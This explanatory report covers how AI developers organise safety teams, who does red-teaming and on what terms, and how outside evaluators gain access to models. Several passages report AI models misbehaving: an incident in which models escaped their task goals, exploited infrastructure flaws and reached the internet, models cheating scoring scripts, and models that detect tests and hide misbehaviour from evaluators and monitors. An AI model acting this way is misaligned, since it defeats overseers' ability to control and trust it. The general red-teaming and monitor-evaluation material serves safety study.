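DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported on 28 August that Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind, its AI research division, to its global affairs organisation. The move was part of a wider reorganisation in early September. Earlier in August, Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reported that DeepMind's chief was changing roles and that its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, would become the division's senior vice-president.

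The team would stay together rather than be spread across other teams, but it would be further from the people who build models and closer to those who handle lobbying and public policy. According to DIGITIMES, some people inside Google feared that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech, a group that supports whistleblowers, also raises a concern about access in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

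Access may be the more serious problem. A team can examine an unfinished model only if the researchers who control it grant permission and explain how it works. Inside DeepMind, the responsibility team and those researchers shared senior managers who could settle disputes between them. After the move, a dispute might have to go up through two parts of Google. The worry about independence is harder to judge. Leaving DeepMind could free the team from pressure to release a model on time, but a global affairs department represents the company to governments and so has its own reasons to prefer good news. Both articles appeared before the move took effect, so these concerns are predictions.

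The transfer also makes safety staff harder to count. The team was about three times the size of the technical safety staff that the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated for all of Google DeepMind, presumably because much responsibility work falls outside technical research. A count that covers only DeepMind could now miss up to 90 people, even if they all still do the same jobs.

### Anthropic's company-wide goals

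Anthropic has specialists in security, safeguards, alignment and policy, but many of the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap also depend on other departments. It publishes the goals partly as a "forcing function", meaning that a dated public commitment should make departments cooperate when no single manager is in charge of them all.

Some of the goals would suit a specialist team. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have a largely automated red-teaming method that finds more than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty combined. A group with enough computing power and access to the safeguards could build most of that on its own.

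Some of Anthropic's safety goals depend on almost all of its staff. By January 2027, it wants central records of all its critical AI development, so that AI systems can search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Every team that trains a model would have to record its work in a usable form. Another goal, due in October 2026, was to check training data systematically against Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Alignment specialists can design that check, but other staff who produce training data would have to change their work when it finds a problem.

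A published goal is a weaker commitment than a budget. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" security research from 15 May to 30 September because it expected larger safety benefits from putting the resources into hardening its existing systems. On the same day it removed its section on data retention because it had decided that other internal processes would provide enough pressure to finish that work. Both decisions may have been sensible, but they show that Anthropic can revise the goals when resources run short, as long as it does so in public.

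Anthropic removes sensitive details from the published roadmap but gives the full version to all full-time staff, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A safety specialist who needs help from another department can therefore point to a goal that both departments can see. How much that helps depends on what happens to a manager whose department misses its deadline.

### Why put safety staff in other teams?

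Chen's argument for OpenAI's merger was largely about timing. A developer can fix a problem in a model fairly cheaply while it is still choosing the training data and environments. If the problem is found after the model is finished and the launch date is set, the developer may have to choose between repeating expensive training and adding a filter that hides the problem. Faster releases strengthen this argument because they leave less time for a review at the end, but they also put more pressure on any safety researcher who belongs to the model team and shares its deadline.

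One reason to place safety staff inside other teams is that people who build a system know things about it that an outside reviewer has to work out. In the case of Anthropic's flawed training environments, a reviewer has to understand exactly what the scoring script checks to see that a model can score well by cheating, and the script's author already knows this. The case for specialists is that an author can easily overlook their own mistake, and someone who has reviewed hundreds of environments may recognise a trick that the author has never met.

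Placing safety staff inside other teams can also make it more likely that someone acts on a finding. A separate team has to persuade another manager to prioritize a repair, while an engineer who finds a fault in their own team's system may be able to fix it the same afternoon. Anthropic makes a related point about security, which it says depends on the weakest link, so many small things have to go right. A central team could list those things but could hardly do them all itself.

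When a company says that safety is everybody's job, it can be hard to identify who is responsible if the work isn't done. Anthropic told Parmy Olson that safety was embedded across its key teams. That may be true, but outsiders have no simple way to check how many hours those teams spend on safety.

### Why keep a separate team?

The usual argument for a separate safety team is that it protects resources. OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently never received the computing power it was promised, which looks like strong evidence against that argument. But people could identify the shortfall only because OpenAI had promised a specific amount to a named team. If it had promised that all its research teams would take safety seriously, nobody could have shown how much computing power was missing. A separate budget at least makes cuts visible, though this protects the team only if the company's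 leaders care who sees them.

The second reason for a separate team is independence. Staff who assess a model should not lose a bonus or a promotion because their findings delay it, and a manager with no stake in the launch can protect them. But a separate team does not guarantee such a manager. Google's responsibility team stayed together and moved closer to the company's lobbyists, while OpenAI's risk leaders ultimately reported to research. Employees in both arrangements also depend on the company for their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three researchers over an alleged leak to an outside safety organisation.

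A separate team can also consider how risks that look manageable individually might combine. A cyber specialist might find that a model can break into a network but assume that it will stay inside its test environment. A security engineer might know that the environment has a weakness but assume that no model would look for it. The Hugging Face incident combined such problems. According to OpenAI, models under reduced safeguards acted against the goals of their assigned tasks, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. Someone had to consider the models' abilities, their behaviour and the security of the computers together. That need is the best argument for having one leader for all severe risks. It is also why the division of Preparedness by subject matters more than whether OpenAI kept the team's name. The argument is limited, however, because OpenAI had such a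 team when the incident occurred.

David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches, puts less weight on structure. In an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, summarised in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he argued that the main problem was a culture of hurrying from one launch to the next. He also argued that AI developers need overlapping protections like those of nuclear power plants and busy airports, so that one human error does not lead to disaster. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

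His comparison suggests using both arrangements. Engineers inside each team would look for problems as they worked, and a separate group would check again without relying on their conclusions. The company would pay twice for some of the work, and the second group would sometimes delay a launch over a problem that turned out not to exist. A developer that is merging its teams to move faster may not want to accept the extra expense or the delays.

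### What would show which works better?

The two sides make different predictions, and a developer could test many of them with records that it probably already keeps.

| What to measure | Result that would favour distributed staff | Result that would favour a separate team |
|---|---|---|
| Time from finding a flaw to repairing it | Shorter when the finder belongs to the team that owns the system | No longer when the finder comes from outside |
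| When a safety finding first changes a model | Earlier in training | Just as early, because the team has access from the start |
| Computing power promised and delivered for safety | Model teams keep paying for tests near a deadline | Only a separate budget survives a deadline |
| Warnings that managers rejected and that later proved correct | Fewer, because managers understand them better | Fewer, because the people who decide have no stake in the launch |
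| Harm that involved several kinds of risk | No more common without a central team | Less common with one |

No developer appears to have published a comparison of this kind. Anthropic came close to reporting one of the measures when it admitted that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments. To show whether team structure mattered, it would also need to report how often this happened and whether reviewers from the environment's own team did it more often than other reviewers. Kokotajlo's estimate is a rough measure of retention, but there is no matching figure for people who did similar work inside product teams.

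It would be hard to judge the effect of OpenAI's team merger by comparing incidents before and after it, because OpenAI's models were also becoming more capable, its releases were speeding up and several of its safety leaders were leaving. Any of these changes could explain an increase in incidents the following year, while the extra monitoring that OpenAI added after Hugging Face might explain a decrease. Severe incidents are also too rare for one company's annual total to be very informative.

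A developer could get a clearer answer by planting faults. Anthropic already intends to test its alignment assessments on models it has deliberately made misaligned. It could test its staff in a similar way by hiding known flaws in training environments, then assigning some environments to reviewers from the team that built them and the rest to a separate group. The company could then count the flaws each group found and the warnings people dismissed, and measure how long the repairs took.

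## Who does the red-teaming, and on what terms?

In some of the largest red-teaming exercises, most of the testers were not employees of the developer. According to Ofcom, Meta hired 350 red-teamers to test Llama 2, and only about 20 of them belonged to its internal team. The others included outside experts and contract workers.

Red-teamers can try the same attack on the same model under very different working conditions. An employee draws a salary and may know the engineer who maintains the model's filter, while a crowdworker earns a few dollars for a batch of conversations and may never learn whether anyone fixed the faults they found. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should study these conditions as well as the models. The table gives typical terms, mainly from that essay and Ofcom. The pay figures are from Ofcom.

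| Who | Selection | Pay | Access to the model | Job security | Influence over repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | The developer hires them, or asks its engineers to test alongside other work | Salary | Often the widest, including some internal workings | The most secure | Direct contact with the people who make repairs |
| Contracted experts | The developer invites them for their knowledge of a subject | About $100 an hour for GPT-4; sometimes credits or prestige instead | An unreleased model, for a limited time | Until the project ends | A report to the developer |
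| Vendors' staff | The vendor recruits them for a client's project | Set by the vendor | Whatever the client allows | Depends on the vendor and its contracts | Through the vendor's report to the client |
| Crowdworkers | They sign up on a platform, which may require a qualification | $15 to $20 an hour at Anthropic in 2022 | Usually a chat window | None beyond the current task | Almost none |
| Public volunteers | They attend an event or try a model at home | None | A chat window, which organisers may have to negotiate | None | Depends on the developer's goodwill |
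| Bounty hunters | They join a company's programme | A reward for each flaw they find | The product or a test version of it | None | They document a flaw, and the company decides whether to fix it |

Permanent employees have the most security, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request, and that a non-disclosure agreement may stop them from raising concerns in public. A crowdworker can refuse a task but loses the pay for it. Ofcom notes that some developers prohibit outside red-teaming, so a volunteer who tests a model without an invitation could lose their account or even face legal action.

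### How a red team runs an exercise

A red team begins by choosing the harms to look for. Ofcom distinguishes open-ended exercises, in which testers explore a model for anything worrying, from targeted ones, which might focus on a harm named in law or one that users have complained about. The team then imagines who could cause the harm. A teenager asking for health tips might get dangerous dieting advice by accident, a fraudster would deliberately ask for a scam, and someone who knew about the filters would use coded language to get round them.

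The harm being tested for largely determines who should do the testing. When the safety-technology company ActiveFence tested several language models, its specialists in subjects such as child safety and hate speech produced more than 20,000 prompts in seven languages, with native speakers writing or translating them. To test for hate speech in Bengali, they used phrases common among Bangladeshi Muslim nationalists hostile to Hindus. A literal translation of an English test would probably have missed those phrases.

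After the attacks, someone has to judge the outputs, which can take just as long. In *STAR* (2024), which describes a Google DeepMind red-teaming method, participants spent 1,614 hours attacking models and 1,622 hours annotating the results. Judges can mark each output as safe or unsafe, or use a finer scale. ActiveFence has used a five-point scale that separates a refusal from a nonsensical answer. A nonsensical answer may do no harm today, but it suggests that the model did not detect the danger in the request and that a more capable version might comply.

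The team uses these judgements to calculate an attack success rate, the proportion of prompts that produced the harm. The rate is only as reliable as the judges. One of Ofcom's interviewees said red-teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content.

The law can also restrict what a team may test. In the UK it is a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse material, so a red team cannot test a model by asking it for such material. Thorn, a child safety organisation, suggests testing separately whether the model can produce pornography and whether it can depict children. A model that can do both could presumably combine them.

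Finally, the developer has to assign staff to fix the flaws that testing found. They may retrain the model, add a filter or plan further tests. Experts told Ofcom that some companies skip this step because they are eager to launch. One said that a company is less likely to fix a flaw that appears only after, for example, more than 20 exchanges, because ordinary users rarely go that far. That reasoning works for accidental harm but not for deliberate misuse, since a determined attacker may spend hours on a model.

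### What one exercise needs

No company publishes the full cost of a red-teaming exercise, so Ofcom estimated the staff time for a fictional one. In the example, a large social media service used mostly by children wants to add a chatbot that can produce text and images. Before launch, the service tests whether the chatbot will generate content about eating disorders. The team has 12 people: a specialist in AI, a specialist in the harm, and ten technologists.

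| Phase | AI specialist (days) | Harm specialist (days) | Technologists (days) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble the team | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Set objectives and scope | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Develop scenarios | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Run the attacks | 5 | 0 | 50 | 55 |
| Analyse the results | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Write the report | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 38 | 33 | 72 | 143 |

The total of 143 person-days is about seven months of work for one person. The attacks account for only 38% of it. The harm specialist helps decide what the team should look for and whether it has found it, but takes no part in the attacks. The attacks go quickly because the team writes some prompts by hand and then has a language model turn them into 10,000 variations.

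In the story, the team finds that the chatbot produces distressing images more readily than distressing text, and that role-play prompts work especially well. The service adds filters for both problems and launches only once they work. Ofcom's estimate leaves out the cost of these repairs, which could easily take longer than the exercise did. It also leaves out the cost of computing power, which Ofcom expects to be minor for most services.

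### Anthropic's crowdworkers and the DEF CON volunteers

Anthropic ran one of the best-documented early exercises, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The company recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. They had to make a model behave badly in conversation and then assess how harmful its replies were. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. The researchers found that these workers could complete at least two such sets an hour, earning at least $15 to $19. Upwork workers received $20 an hour.

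According to Ofcom, Anthropic took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 prompts in this way. About 50 of the 324 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, so most of the dataset reflects the ideas of a small group. If each prompt was one attack, those 50 averaged more than 600 each, while the others averaged about 30. Some workers were also much more effective than others. Ganguli and colleagues collected the data anonymously, so they could not examine whether people's backgrounds influenced the attacks they tried.

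Crowdwork was cheap compared with expert testing. At Mechanical Turk rates, Anthropic would have paid workers between $60,000 and $76,000 for 40,000 conversations. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI invited 50 experts to test the model for 10 to 40 hours each, apparently at about $100 an hour, or between $50,000 and $200,000 in total. For roughly the price of eight months of crowdwork, a developer could buy perhaps two working days from each of 50 experts.

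Red-teaming was also among the less secure jobs that Anthropic offered to crowdworkers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), another of its papers, describes a group of around 30 "select" workers who regularly received high-priority tasks and heard from the researchers every day on Slack. The other workers received mainly red-teaming tasks, and less regularly. Anthropic says it tried to pay everyone significantly above California's minimum wage, and it often gave bonuses to Mechanical Turk workers who ran into technical problems, but neither measure guaranteed them further work.

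In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to make leading language models produce harmful content in a public exercise at DEF CON, one of the world's largest hacking conferences, according to Gillespie and colleagues. They included security consultants and doctoral students in computer science, but the organisers had removed enough technical barriers for novices and even children to take part. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports one participant's observation that attacks drawn from personal experience gave more interesting results.

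The main argument for public red-teaming events is that a developer's own staff have a limited range of experiences. But the volunteers depended on the companies both for access to the models and for any fixes. Gillespie and colleagues also warn that asking people from marginalised groups to test for prejudice against themselves, often without pay, can become exploitative.

### Bounties, expert networks and contests

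Developers have since built more permanent ways to work with outsiders. OpenAI set up its Red Teaming Network in September 2023, with specialists in subjects such as biometrics, finance, persuasion and physics. According to Pendse and colleagues, a red-teamer in this kind of work is assigned a focus area and paid for completing projects within it. A developer can therefore call on a physicist for a week without employing one, but the physicist has no guaranteed income from this work and usually no health benefits.

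Bounty programmes pay for results instead of time. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, worked with the security firm HackerOne to test its AI image tools and chatbot. It gave participants about a hundred descriptions of prohibited images and rewarded them for every vulnerability they found. A member of Snap's safety team told Ofcom that many participants knew little about AI but got past the filters through creativity and persistence. That suggests bounties can attract talented people whom a recruiter would overlook. Bounties also shift the financial risk to the tester. Someone who searches for a week without finding a vulnerability earns nothing, even though their failure is useful evidence that the safeguards work.

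By 2026, the largest developers relied on outsiders to help protect their most capable models. Anthropic offered a bounty for getting past its safeguards, for example, and outside testers tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra. When Anthropic used crowdworkers in 2022, almost any harmful reply counted. Testers now have to defeat specific protections, which takes more skill and leaves less for an untrained crowd to do.

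Contests still attract large numbers of people. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed a researcher who had run competitions to jailbreak models under set conditions. One competition produced more than 2 million chats, far more than the organisers could hire people to read. Another interviewee ran sessions in Spanish and Basque to test models against 22 categories of risk. Smaller events like these can cover languages that a developer's own staff may not speak.

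### What red-teamers say about their managers

Accounts from inside companies are rare because, as Zhang and colleagues note, non-disclosure agreements often hide red-teaming from outsiders. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people who did or managed red-teaming in China, using the first two interviews to refine their questions and the other 15 for the formal study. The participants included company red-teamers, engineers who tested models alongside their main job, staff of outsourcing firms and university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience, and only two were women.

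Many participants described resistance from their own organisation. Red-teaming usually began after developers had built the product, when any serious finding meant expensive changes and a late launch. One participant tested weather-prediction software for an outsourcing firm. His team generated fake disaster reports, which managers at first thought they could use for publicity on social media. When the team then broke into the system and could pause the sensors, the managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. Another participant said that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that they should let the blue team, the defenders, win.

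Other companies did no more than regulators required, a pattern Ren and colleagues call "mediocracy". An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst. An outside expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and had to test whether a government chatbot would repeat them. Tests designed this way can miss any harm that is not on the list.

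Ren and colleagues also describe inertia among red-teamers who know the developers too well. One researcher said that testers who understand how a model was trained tend to attack it in the ways its developers expect. This supports the case for a separate safety team, or at least for testers who do not work with the developers every day.

Red-teamers' low status made all of these problems worse. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns, who were unlikely to insist that a senior manager postpone a launch.

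The study shows that some managers suppress findings, but it does not establish how many do. The most striking episodes each come from a single participant, and the researchers recruited some participants through earlier interviewees. Much of the testing concerned applications such as shopping, social media and therapy, so conditions at the developers of the most advanced models could be better or worse.

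### Who writes the attacks that others reuse?

Many red-teamers take prompts from public datasets instead of writing their own, so the people who compiled those datasets have already decided what counts as harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners in eight countries. Twelve had created their own red-teaming datasets and 10 had reused existing ones. Fifteen were PhD students, and all had computer science backgrounds. Only 3 of the 16 people the researchers invited from industry agreed to take part, compared with 19 of the 60 others. The results therefore mainly describe academic red-teaming.

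The participants' training influenced what they looked for. Twenty of the 22 treated red-teaming as a search through an almost endless space of possible prompts, so they cared about how much of it they covered and how often an attack succeeded. The other two, who specialised in language processing, treated it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or self-contradiction. Nineteen participants tested models with single prompts. One participant's work on longer conversations showed that this could miss an attacker who reveals their intention gradually.

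Individual preferences also affected the datasets. One student chose mostly prompts about illegal acts because he considered them more serious than fake news about celebrities. A scientist collecting prompts about stigmas kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Another participant deleted 100 copyright prompts from an existing dataset because he disagreed with their labels. These choices may all be defensible, but someone who downloads the dataset may not know about them.

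Judging the replies was often difficult too. Participants disagreed over whether a model had failed if it gave bomb-making instructions that would not work. One participant, a researcher working abroad, did not know how to classify questions about smoking cannabis because the law there differed from that of his home country.

None of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming, though one said that only a specialist could tell whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. In Ofcom's fictional exercise, by contrast, the harm specialist does almost a quarter of the work. A developer that relies on public datasets may save the cost of that specialist without realising that the datasets' creators didn't pay for one either.

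### Is the work moving to vendors overseas?

In an essay, Gillespie and three colleagues at Microsoft Research fear that red-teaming will follow the path of content moderation, the work of reviewing and removing harmful social media posts. Many platforms first used their own employees for moderation and later came to depend on contract labour. The researchers see "increasing efforts" to move red-teaming from employees to data-work vendors, often overseas. They expect the vendors' workers to have weaker legal protection, worse conditions and few chances of promotion. They say the essay is not based on a particular empirical study, so its claims need checking against other evidence.

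Plenty of evidence shows that developers outsource red-teaming. Meta used contract workers for Llama 2, OpenAI used four outside organisations for Astra, and two of Ren and colleagues' participants worked for independent red-teaming companies. Smaller developers have a particular reason to outsource, since they may not be able to afford their own red team.

It is less clear that the work is moving away from employees. Showing that would require figures from the same companies over several years, which developers have not published. Two of the best-known early exercises, Anthropic's in 2022 and OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, already relied heavily on outsiders. Developers may have used outside labour from the start and then added both employees and vendors as red-teaming grew.

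The evidence that the work is going overseas is weaker still. The essay's example of outsourced labour is Anthropic's crowdwork, but all those workers were in the United States. So were the participants in *STAR*, which cites logistical reasons. Zhang and colleagues mention international crowdworkers but give no numbers. But these examples cannot rule out a large overseas workforce, because vendors can keep their contracts secret, whereas researchers have to describe their workers when they publish a paper.

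The documented pay is better than the comparison with content moderation might suggest. Anthropic's rates were at least California's minimum wage, and participants in *STAR* earned at least a living wage for their location. Gillespie and colleagues say that companies compensate outside experts with prestige, job opportunities and free use of their models instead of money, and mention OpenAI's GPT-4 testers in the same passage. But Ofcom reports that those testers apparently earned about $100 an hour. If so, they each received between $1,000 and $4,000 over six months, which is good hourly pay but not enough to live on.

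This evidence supports concern about insecure income more strongly than concern about low hourly pay. A crowdworker who earns $19 an hour when there is work may still not know what they will earn next month. More information about what vendors pay could change this judgement, because least is known about that part of the market.

### Does red-teaming harm the people who do it?

A content moderator might see a racist post and delete it, but a red-teamer might have to study how white supremacists talk, pretend to be one, get a model to write something racist, record how bad it is, and start again. Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labour" because the tester helps to create the harmful material. They argue that this work can cause moral injury, the guilt and shame people feel after acting against their own values.

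In interviews cited by Pendse and colleagues, red-teamers reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Zhang and colleagues conducted those interviews for a separate study from *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*. Ren and colleagues found that most of their participants' companies offered no formal psychological support. One woman told them that men on her team had found AI-generated pornography distressing, and that a senior colleague said before he resigned that it had affected his sex life. She said her managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered more stable and less likely to quit, and that this moved the harm to other people instead of reducing it.

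By contrast, crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 study felt positive about the tasks when asked about their well-being. Their job may have been easier than looking at pornography all day. Those who disliked the work could also stop after a few conversations, so the survey may have mostly reached people who were content with it. Neither this survey nor the interviews can show how common psychological harm is among red-teamers.

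Much of the remaining argument relies on comparisons with other occupations. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 content moderators in which 93.1% had moderate to severe distress, and distress was higher among those who saw disturbing material more often. But moderators may screen thousands of real images and videos a day. The risk could be much lower for a red-teamer who reads text written by a model and knows that no real person appears in it.

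Pendse and colleagues believe taking an active part may make the work worse in a different way. They point out that veterans who killed someone in war have more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers account for how much violence each group saw. Red-teamers harm nobody, so a closer comparison is an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character for answering questions wrongly. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew the character was not real, and the effect was weaker but still present when they communicated with it only by text. This makes some distress among red-teamers plausible, but does not show that the distress lasts or makes people ill.

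### Protecting red-teamers

Many of the protections that Pendse and colleagues propose come from occupations with similar demands. Actors use "de-roling" routines to separate themselves from a character, and a red-teamer could similarly use a separate account or computer profile for attacks. Journalists who work with violent images learn to treat exposure like a dose of radiation and to watch for signs of overexposure, such as drinking more or sleeping badly. Managers could vary people's assignments, pay experienced colleagues to provide support, and tell red-teamers which safeguards resulted from their work.

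Some companies already take simple steps to limit testers' distress. Snap and HackerOne blurred explicit images until a tester chose to reveal them, and Anthropic set up online spaces where its red-teamers could talk to each other. Research on content moderators gives some support for the online spaces, since moderators who talked to colleagues reported less distress. Moderators also reported less distress if their employer made mental-health services available, but those who used the services were not significantly better off. People in greater distress may be more likely to seek help, which would hide any benefit. None of these findings comes from a trial with red-teamers.

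Having a therapist available does not prove an exercise is safe. The DEF CON event's organisers apparently took it as a good sign that nobody used the therapists on call. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may avoid help because of stigma or because they do not realise they need it.

Crowdworkers are especially hard to protect because they often decide whether to take part based only on a task description. OpenAI's guidance on external red-teaming recommends informed consent, fair pay and mental-health resources. Task designers can warn workers about the subject and let them opt out, but cannot know exactly what the model will produce. If the platform pays only for completed tasks, a worker who stops because the content is upsetting loses money. The right to opt out would protect workers better if they were still paid for the time already spent.

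Contract workers also tend to lack the health insurance that would pay for treatment. Pendse and colleagues suggest an organisation modelled on SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors and broadcasters. Its members can qualify for health cover by earning about $27,500 or working enough days, even if the work was not continuous. A similar body for red-teamers could arrange insurance for people who work for several developers in a year and bargain with those developers for paid recovery time after a session.

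## What do outside evaluators do, and who controls their access?

Crowdworkers usually see only a chat window. Outside evaluators often need more, such as unreleased models, training records and conversations with staff, and the developer decides how much they get. The terms of access depend largely on whether the evaluators work under contract, for a government, or as assessors embedded at the developer.

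| Question | Contracted testing | Government testing | Embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Usually the developer | The government | The developer, or the evaluator's donors |
| Who sets the scope? | The developer chooses the risk, and the tester often chooses the methods | The institute and the developer agree on it | The two sides negotiate it, and the developer can refuse |
| Who sees the evidence? | The tester sees how the model behaves, but seldom how the developer trained it | Government staff, who may also get unprotected models and documents about the safeguards | The assessors, within agreed limits |
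| Who approves publication? | Often the developer | No single rule; institutes and developers have both published results | Usually the assessor decides, but the developer can remove confidential details |

### Testing a model before its release

OpenAI has let outsiders evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4. It describes this as open-ended testing, in which each team uses its own methods to assess a particular risk. The GPT-5 tests included deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given testers early checkpoints (versions saved during training) of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. It named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, among its outside testers.

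METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research* page, although developers give it access to models and free use of them. It is funded by donations, and its *Updates* page lists about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026.

Sometimes METR reviews a developer's own account of the risks instead of testing a model. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR used unpublished evidence for the review and tried to mark where that evidence had influenced its conclusions, but it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several developers. METR first wrote a private report for each, the developers approved which of their secrets it could disclose,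 and METR then wrote the public version.

Tests of a nearly finished model have become harder to interpret. In May 2026, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argued that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A month later, after testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that it might be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who sees only the final model cannot distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour. METR concluded that telling the two apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

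### What government testers get

The US institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, got access through agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their release. UK AISI had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it that June, and had shared the results with the US institute.

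By 2025 Anthropic was giving both institutes prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with different levels of protection, including none. Testers could first develop an attack on an unprotected model and then work out how to get it past the filters. They could also see the scores the filters assigned and read internal documents on known weaknesses. Anthropic and the institutes were in contact every day during critical phases.

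These arrangements were voluntary, so a developer could choose not to submit a model. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* links to a report that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. An institute that gets a model may still be unable to check the version customers will use. UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

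### The first evaluators inside the developers

In an exercise that METR described in March 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. OpenAI hosted a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could study internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI issued to them never left the premises.

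OpenAI received a 61-page report on the weaknesses outside researchers found, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, which would let them observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

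Ten days later OpenAI published the principles it wanted outside assessors to follow. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that much of the work would concern the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing an activity's risks adequately. Assessors would check whether the evidence supported those arguments and whether staff had kept to the conditions in them. OpenAI would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. Starting from safety cases gave assessors clear claims to test, but it also meant that OpenAI had framed their initial questions.

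### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a research lab that makes tools for analysing the behaviour of AI agents.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | OpenAI and the public, in two reports |
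| Goodfire | Use interpretability to monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment would test its monitors | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI and the public, after redactions |
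| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Approved models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI and the public |

Outside evaluators commit different amounts of time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, but its overview doesn't give a team size. Press coverage gives neither a team size nor a duration for METR and Goodfire.

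Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, which here means a model undermining the controls on itself or its successors. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's first report will cover training incentives, and its second will cover the other three claims.

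OpenAI can limit what Apollo sees as well as what Apollo publishes. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, says that access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not solely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names.

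The publication rules quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding looks bad. Apollo can tell readers how the removal affects its conclusions. It cannot publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

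Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor stopped working for a week during training. If Apollo can find the gap in the monitoring records, it can report the failure without an attestation. If those records fall outside the agreed period, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said, so readers would know that something was missing but not how serious it was.

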